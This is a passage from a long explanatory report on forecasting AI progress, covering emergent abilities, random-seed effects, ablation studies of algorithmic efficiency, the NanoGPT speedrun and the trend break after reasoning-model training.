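Researchers have also seen abrupt changes within single training runs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a model's predictions benefit from text earlier in the same passage. In every model with more than one layer, this benefit rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 to around 0.4 in units of loss. Loss is a smooth measure, so the scoring can't have created the jump. But the jump came at about the same point in training regardless of model size, so a chart of finished models would not show it.

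Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such a jump. They used small public models with 14 to 410 million parameters and asked them, among other things, to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In a typical run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between two saved versions of the model. At the same moment, the model's attention changed. (Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses for the next prediction.)

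To check that a change in attention patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns from just after the jump and put them into the version of the model from just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. This is strong evidence that something real had changed inside the model, although the tasks were very simple and the models were tiny by current standards.

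### Luck in training

Most charts of ability against size show one training run per size, because large runs are expensive. But the result of a run also depends on its random seed, a number that sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. They tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result flipped from failure to success.

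For example, suppose that 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four successive model sizes. If someone trains one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, and they may conclude that the third size unlocked the ability. With different seeds, they might see a success at the second size and a failure at the third. Only an average over many runs at each size would show the steady rise.

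The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. On this evidence, each model really has either learned the skill or not, and its size changes the odds that it has. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers (or, in another series, fewer than two attention heads per layer), and models had to be well above that minimum before most runs succeeded.

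The researchers couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch 80 times, so they made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, reset each copy's last layer to different random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large did not split at 10%. The main difference between the groups was whether a copy answered in the required format, so the experiment shows more about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge.

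Baherwani and colleagues found that chance played a similar role when they trained ten models of each size, each with a different random seed. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the repeated sequence, while all ten did at every size from 160 million parameters up. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier in training.

### Sudden and unpredictable are different things

In their definition, Wei and colleagues treat sudden appearance and unpredictability as the same property, but an ability can have one without the other.

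| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Pretraining loss in a well-tuned series of models | The score on a multiple-choice test, when wrong answers gain and lose probability erratically |
| Sudden | Getting all 30 tokens right, when accuracy per token follows a known curve | A sharp bend far beyond the largest model anyone has tested |

Snell, Wallace and colleagues objected to the mirage argument in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), saying that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. A program with one wrong line may not run. If the share of working programs goes from 0.1% to 74%, users have gained something new, even if accuracy on individual tokens improved smoothly. This is a good argument that the gain was sudden, but it doesn't show that the gain was unpredictable, because anyone with a reliable curve for token accuracy could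 have calculated it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that forecasters may find smooth measures only in hindsight, because people look for them only after they notice a jump on the natural measure. It also points out that one of the best ways to discover new abilities is to release a model and see how people use it, which works only once the model is good enough to be useful.

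A score can also be unpredictable without any jump. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It checked, at each step in calculating a score, how closely the result for each question tracked training compute.

On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step in scoring, dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, left only about 40% of the questions above 0.75. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

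Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a 40% probability gets the question right if three wrong options have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one wrong option has 60%. A forecaster who knows only the 40% can't tell which will happen, and these effects don't cancel out over many questions.

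Switching to the Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation, because that score also depends on the wrong answers. The 2023 paper recommended smooth measures for forecasting, but this result shows that smoothness isn't enough. It may also help explain why Lourie, Hu and Cho found a regular trend on only 39% of tasks. Schaeffer and his colleagues suggested in 2024 fitting a separate curve to each wrong answer, but the probability of a wrong answer can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

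### Seeing a jump before it comes

When small models fail a task almost every time, the simplest way to measure their ability is to give them more attempts. A model that succeeds once in 800 attempts will probably score zero in 10 attempts, but should succeed about ten times in 8,000. A forecaster can then extrapolate the success rate to larger models, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding results. The number of attempts needed rises quickly as success gets rarer. At a success rate of one in a million, ten successes take about 10 million attempts. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, and it doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

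Snell and colleagues tried to predict the point at which an ability would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them a little further on examples of one task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only saw examples in a prompt, and with more fine-tuning examples they did so at an even higher loss.

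The method has three stages. First, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples. Next, they fitted the scores with

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, B is the score before that point and A is the steepness of the rise. E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, approximately as

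E = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants from the fit. Finally, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on the exam benchmark MMLU, 3.9 times less on grade-school maths, and about 2 times less on two other tests. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability covered a roughly 1,000-fold difference in compute, but only for problems that small models could sometimes solve.

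Even these short leads depend on a generous definition of success. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. The 2022 scaling formula implies that a model trained with about 10^22 FLOP would need roughly five times the compute to lower its loss by that much, so the permitted error corresponds to about as much compute as the lead. This comparison is rough because the formula was fitted to different text, and many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1.

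They also made a prediction for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They expected the ability to appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model to check this on. The method needs examples of the task, so researchers can't use it to predict an ability that nobody has thought of.

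Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, changed the scaling formula instead. Their version allows the line on a logarithmic chart to bend. With one bend, which they call a break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or score and x is compute, data or some other measure of scale. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope before the break. The slope changes by c₁ around x = d, and a smaller f makes this break sharper. Each further break multiplies the second term by another factor of the same form.

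Caballero and colleagues point out that, given enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. They therefore tested it on larger scales that they had left out of the fit. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14% of either. In most of these tests, however, the data used for the fit already included the region around a break, so the formula was extending a curve that had already begun to bend.

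They also used the formula to study the limits of prediction, one of which follows from its form. Suppose a break lies at ten times the scale of the largest model tested. If the break is gradual, with f = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, it already changes the second term by about 5% at that model's scale, which careful measurements might detect. If it is sharp, with f = 0.1, the expression in brackets differs from 1 by only one part in ten billion, which no realistic experiment could detect. Two curves that fit all the available data equally well could therefore predict completely different performance at larger scales.

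### What would settle the question

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some jumps in ability but not all. It says it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

A developer could test this for a particular ability by choosing the measures before training, at least one of them smooth, and then training models at ten closely spaced sizes, with perhaps 20 random seeds at each size. If the smooth measure improves steadily with size across all the runs, the jump came from the scoring. If the runs split into two groups, each model either learned the skill or didn't, and size only changed the odds. If all the runs improve abruptly at the same size, there is a real threshold in scale.

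*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends varying the prompt and scoring easy and hard questions separately, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold. Another check it recommends is looking for the mechanism inside the model, as Baherwani and colleagues did.

A real jump in ability might still be predictable, so predictability needs a separate test. No developer will train a leading model 20 times to find out, but one could publish a list of expected new abilities before a single large run, as in the test of Yudkowsky's remark, and give a probability for each. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 abilities given a 70% chance should appear.

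## Whether past gains came from many small discoveries or a few large ones

A steady yearly total is a safe basis for forecasting only if many discoveries contribute to it. Estimates such as the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 combine all the methods, so they can't show whether many contributed. Researchers can learn which methods mattered only by rebuilding the old ones and training with them again. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and later revised.

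### Taking a modern transformer apart

The team started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer that had the usual modern components. In a test called an ablation, they replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a target every version could meet.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
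| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | After attention | Before attention | 1.87× |
| Procedure for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple calculation inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05× |

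No single change halved the compute needed. Forecasters usually assume that efficiency gains multiply, so that a 2× and a 3× improvement together give 6×. On that assumption, the modern transformer should have needed 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the older architecture, but the measured reduction was 7.9 times.

Most of the shortfall comes from the small improvements. Multiplying the separate gains from four of them suggests that they made the transformer 3.55 times as efficient as the original 2017 design. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference in efficiency was only 1.33 times. They compared reversing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Ablating one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

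The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, but individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. On a logarithmic scale, the small improvements account for 14% of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM if we use the fitted curves, and 56% if we use the individual runs. So at this tiny scale, the experiments don't clearly establish that one large discovery outweighed the small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues also added estimates from other studies for changes they hadn't tested. Better datasets might be worth 3×, better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.6×, and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, 2×. These bring the total to about 76×, far below 22,000×.

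### A gain that grows with compute

The team then trained each architecture at a series of sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results, with C as training compute in FLOP:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, because their scaling exponents differ. When the transformer gets ten times the compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times its previous compute to keep up. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a lower loss. The 2017 and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made after 2017 hardly changed how well the architecture scales.

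The other scale-dependent gain came in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues rebalanced parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from the 2022 formula instead of training new models. The rebalancing makes little difference at 10^20 FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they assumed for 2023. The formula gives a factor of about 46 at 10^25 FLOP, even with no further discoveries.

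Extending the curves to the 2023 level gives a total gain of 3,360×. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total have to be worked out from their logarithms:

| Change | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.13 | 100% |

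Two changes account for 88% of the gain, and most of that comes from the transformer, since the other change contributed only a factor of 3.7. Whether the transformer counts as one discovery depends partly on how we define a discovery. It combined attention, normalisation and shortcut connections between layers, which researchers had introduced separately in the preceding years, but someone still had to work out how to put them together.

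### How far to trust the 88%

The largest model in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure of 352 depends on extrapolating about 100,000-fold in compute. Anson Ho, who reviewed an earlier version for Epoch AI, called that extrapolation heroic and wanted the team to get more compute.

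A small error in the slopes has a large effect over that distance. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

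Tuning is a harder problem because it could affect the slopes themselves. Researchers long thought that SGD was much worse than AdamW for transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Few people have tuned LSTMs at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might shrink the transformer's lead or change how it grows.

The treatment of mixture-of-experts probably errs the other way. They counted it as a constant 2× gain, but in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20. The two studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both found that it grew with compute. If that is right, "everything else" included a third large change.

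The study's biggest omission is data. Its experiments used a single collection of web text, so its figure for improvements in datasets came from other work. Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of datasets directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using the newest text had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the newest recipe.

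The transformer was already standard by 2019, so this experiment gives some idea of progress in years without an invention of that size. The combined gain was 1.57× a year. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain from data came in many small steps, because each year's collection combined several changes in how people gathered and filtered web pages. Patel and Han think that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

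Ho suspects that both explanations are partly right. He noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than a method whose benefit grows with scale.

### Why the line between compute and discovery blurs

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the amount of compute. Suppose the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's. A researcher who compares 2025 models with LSTMs would report an extra tenfold gain from better methods over those seven years, even though the methods had not changed since the switch.

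The measured rate therefore depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the team assumes a constant 2× advantage over transformers. Both calculations are correct, but a developer who already uses transformers needs the second to see how fast methods are improving.

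Forecasters can count the same progress twice if they use a transformer scaling law to project the effect of more compute and then add the historical rate of gain from better methods. Part of that historical rate came from the transformer's growing lead over older designs, which the steeper transformer curve already includes.

The size of the correction depends on the level of compute. Using figures from the earlier version of the study, Forethought put the gain at about 21,400× with compute growing as it actually did, and at 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. These gains correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The transformer still accounts for most of the 155× gain.

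Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the problem is much smaller for the companies themselves. He wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips, so only gains available at a fixed level of compute matter. He illustrated the difference with a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one, using new methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

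- The usual calculation starts from the 2026 model. If the 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match it, the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3×.
- The calculation at fixed compute starts from a smaller model, trained with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that one, the gain is 2.5×.

In this example, tripling the compute inflates the gain by about a third. A longer interval can inflate it much more. In another of Davidson's invented cases, a method worth 1.1× when researchers discover it is worth 4× after compute has grown a thousandfold. He thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and their figures should be nearly right.

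This reply works for a company that compares each new recipe with the one before. Both recipes are transformers, so the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison. The reply doesn't work for estimates that span a decade, and Davidson is guessing about how companies measure. Frequent measurement also doesn't settle whether the gains came from many small discoveries or a few large ones, since accurate quarterly figures could still include one very large jump.

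Compute also affects which methods people find. A method that saves 10% of compute in a small experiment is easy to overlook or mistake for luck, but it becomes hard to miss if it saves a factor of 100 at larger scale. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that someone would soon have noticed. This gives some support to the claim that more compute leads people to new methods. But other methods lose their advantage at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

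### A contest with 77 small steps

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that began in 2024. Entrants try to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. The code for every record is public, so outsiders can see what each improvement was.

METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026 with the help of an AI model. Together the records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31, or a little under 5% per record on average. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newer software library or changing how the batch size grows during training, multiplied the speed by about 21. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied it by only about 1.5 more, even though they included Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters that developers later used in much larger models. On a logarithmic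 scale, the shallow and moderate ideas account for 89% of the gain, almost the reverse of the MIT result.

However, much of the speed-up came from ideas that were already known. METR sorted the records by origin and found that methods taken directly from papers or software gave a 6.7× speed-up, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6×. The contest also began with a transformer and holds the training data fixed, so it could hardly have produced another change as large as the move from the LSTM to the transformer.

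Progress was uneven even with so many small steps. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that level until July, and then fell by another fifth in three months. Some of this unevenness is to be expected when people run out of known methods to import and have to find new ones.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the contest with the MIT study, which Gundlach led. It estimates that the contest's efficiency gains, measured from the original GPT-2 of 2019, come to about 1.6× a year, almost exactly what the MIT study implies for models trained with a similar amount of compute. None of the contest's methods clearly becomes more valuable with scale, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some probably won't work in larger models. Many small discoveries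 can evidently sustain progress, but the rate in the contest was well below the several times a year that most estimates give.

AI agents can now search for such improvements on a large scale. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that mainly allows changes to how the program adjusts the parameters. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 processor-hours, the record had fallen 2%, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. The agents beat the human record, so there were still small gains to find, though by then each one took a lot of computation.

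Developers of the largest models seem to see a mixture. Dario Amodei has written that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. It takes nearly 13 improvements of 1.2× to equal one of 10×, so the rare large ones could easily contribute as much as all the small ones. Byrnes suspects that some of these gains only recover efficiency that was lost earlier. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and it then finds a way to get back to 60%, its engineers might count the recovery as a 1.5× improvement.

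### Large jumps in other fields

Progress is also very unequal in the rest of computing. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) found that many families of algorithms had stagnated, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. An average across the families would show steady growth, but few of them improved that way.

Their work also contains a close parallel to scale-dependent gains. Computing Community Consortium (2024) reports an example from Jayson Lynch, who also worked on the MIT study, in which the task is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers and the best one takes about n, a speedup of roughly n². For a list of 100 numbers, the speedup is 10,000-fold, less than the 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over the same 30 years. For a million numbers,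 it is a trillion-fold. Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more therefore depends on the length of the list.

The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in technology more broadly. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons are a clear case, because they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The group searched for trends where it suspected a jump, so its collection shows that large jumps happen but doesn't reliably show how often.

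By that measure, the transformer was a modest jump. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was worth about two years of average progress. But a search for jumps can miss a method whose value grows with scale. On the MIT curves, the 2017-style transformer was worth about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and reached its full effect only after compute grew roughly ten-million-fold. A single discovery can therefore look like a smooth trend for years, and that trend would slow if compute stopped growing.

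### The data that would settle it

Most of the evidence that could resolve this question is inside AI companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency first among the things they want companies to publish. Karthik Tadepalli's GovAI study, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that this rate was the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute or people.

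A yearly rate would help forecasters but wouldn't show where the gains came from. To show that, a company would have to list every change to its training recipe over several years, with the date and the compute saved at three or four scales. It could leave out how the methods work, which it has most reason to keep secret. The list would also need to cover data and post-training. The company should test the changes together as well as separately, because the ablations show that multiplying the separate savings can give a misleading total.

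Outsiders could then rank the changes by the logarithm of each one's gain. If the best 2 out of 50 supplied most of the gain at fixed compute, next year's progress would depend heavily on luck. If the best 10 supplied only a third, the historical average would be a reasonable forecast as long as research effort held up. It would also help to know how many ideas failed, since METR points out that records include only the successes.

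Researchers could test part of this question without the companies' help by training a well-tuned LSTM with 10^20 FLOP, about a thousand times more than any LSTM in the MIT experiments. The fitted curves predict that it would reach a loss of about 3.7, compared with 3.1 for a 2017-style transformer. If its loss came out close to the transformer's, the 352-fold gain and the 88% would both be far too high.

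## What reinforcement learning did to the trend

The estimates of past gains from better methods mostly stop in 2023, just before the largest change in training since the transformer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Other companies soon released similar models. Reasoning training is the best recent test of whether anyone can foresee a new method, because the papers that led to it and the benchmark scores from before and after it are public.

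### How reasoning training works

In reasoning training, a simple program can do the grading, so the developer needs many problems whose answers the program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical answer or coding tasks with tests.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model with an algorithm called GRPO. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes how the model answers the same question several times. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

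advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

In the simplest case, the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even tokens that had no effect on the answer. Over many problems, useful habits such as checking a result become more common because they appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

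If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a type of problem 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 10%, the chance is 81%. The same training program can therefore be useless on one base model and work well on a slightly better one. This is one way that a method's success could depend on the compute used to train the base model.

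### From prompts to o1

Most of the ideas behind reasoning training were public years before o1. In January 2022, Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When they put a few worked solutions in the prompt, the largest PaLM model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 18% to 57%. They hadn't trained the model any further, so it must already have had some of this ability.

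Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *STaR*. They had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning for each question, trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, so that the model could also learn from problems it couldn't yet solve. It scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday questions, compared with 60.0% when the same model was fine-tuned to answer directly. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On grade-school maths, STaR scored only about 11%.

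A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so some researchers tried to reward each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a grader. When this grader chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct solution for 78% of a sample of competition maths problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers.

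OpenAI never published its training method for o1, but it reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. DeepSeek described its method when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct answers and the right format, and accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried grading individual steps and searching through a tree of possible solutions, but reported little success with either, so the method that worked was closer to STaR than to the more elaborate methods of 2023.

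R1's extra training also took relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that the extra training for R1 took about 6 × 10^23, or 18% more. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, and the original DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1. The 6.6-point difference is about what the best models without reasoning training were gaining in a year. A rough conversion from Ho and colleagues' estimate of the returns to compute suggests that using 18% more compute with the old method would have added less than one point.

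### What people could have predicted in 2023

By mid-2023, an attentive reader could have outlined the coming method. Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and Diplomacy, did so publicly that July when he joined OpenAI. Programs play those games much better when they have more time to compute before each move, and he wanted to make such methods general. He thought success might bring far better language models, even if their answers took a thousand times as much computation.

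Some earlier measurements supported the idea. Andy Jones found in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that a program playing Hex could make up for ten times less training by doing about 15 times more computation during play. In December 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a language model after pretraining, including chain-of-thought prompting. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase, although developing them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

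These people were right about the direction, which counts against the strongest version of the view that new methods cannot be foreseen. But Brown gave neither a date nor a benchmark score, and someone who relied on the best OpenAI paper of 2023 for the details would probably have bet on grading individual steps. Researchers at the time also had high hopes for replacements for the transformer, and those replacements have changed the trend much less. A fair test of foresight would also count those hopes.

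The delay was hard to predict too. STaR appeared 30 months before o1, possibly because base models were too weak for the method to work on hard problems until about 2024. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models support this explanation, since they brought no meaningful gains on the olympiad qualifying exam. But the method might also have worked earlier if a company had been willing to spend enough on it. In that case, the date depended on one company's decisions, whereas forecasters could have extrapolated improvements in base models.

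### The break in measured ability

Epoch AI has measured the change in two ways. The first analysis, which used models released up to December 2025, fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI score over time and estimated their meeting point from the data. The second analysis, which used data from September 2026, fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning training.

| Analysis | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Start of the faster trend |
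|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines that meet | 8.3 | 15.5 | April 2024 |
| Separate lines | 6 | 14 | September 2024, with a jump |

In the first analysis, the 90% confidence interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the 17 record-setting models, a two-line trend scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra complexity. This is good but not overwhelming evidence of a break in the trend.

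An estimated bend in April 2024 is consistent with reasoning models producing a jump in September, even though April is five months before o1 and the confidence interval ends on 19 August, also before its release. The fitted lines have to meet, so they can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the fitted bend would have to come earlier. Epoch AI's separate lines show how much earlier. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other when o1-preview appeared, and the two cross in February 2024 if extended backwards.

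A forecast that missed the break would have been far too low by June 2026. Extending the trend line for models without reasoning training gives a best score of about 144 for that month, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. At the old rate, scores would have taken almost three more years to reach that level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, used it to predict later scores, then added more data and repeated the test. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

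However, that curve used models that someone had already sorted into two kinds, an advantage no forecaster in 2023 could have had. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. If one of those is closer to the truth, 2024 was just when a gradual acceleration became visible, and 14 points a year is too low a forecast.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. The other three measures rely mostly on maths and programming, where a program can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up may therefore be smaller elsewhere. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

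"Reasoning training" is an imprecise name for what changed. Within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models write long reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer. Benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Ability gained at the same loss

A forecaster who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed this. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but they were 22 points apart in the comparison reported by Lorica and 18 points apart in Epoch AI's September data. At the old rate, even an 18-point gain would have taken about three years, but o3 came out only eleven months after GPT-4o.

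That comparison shows the effect of introducing the method. Ivanov instead measured how ability kept improving afterwards, using 19 models that all had reasoning training and public parameters. They had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted

ECI = a + b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date)

and found that c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. In other words, a model released a year later from an equally good base model scored about seven points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, which is where the figure of 52% comes from.

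Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference. This partly answers the worry that OpenAI's chart mainly reflects a growing emphasis on code in training. But the sample is small, with 19 models from a few companies. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved over time, so the 6.9 points can't all be credited to reinforcement learning.

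OpenAI has suggested pacing AI development by limiting perplexity. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading private models, such a limit could at most halve the rate of progress. According to Lorica, Anthropic pointed out that the limit would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

### A second speed-up, or the same one again

In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and attributed most of the speedup to AI systems helping with the research. If that is right, the trend has broken twice in about two years, for different reasons.

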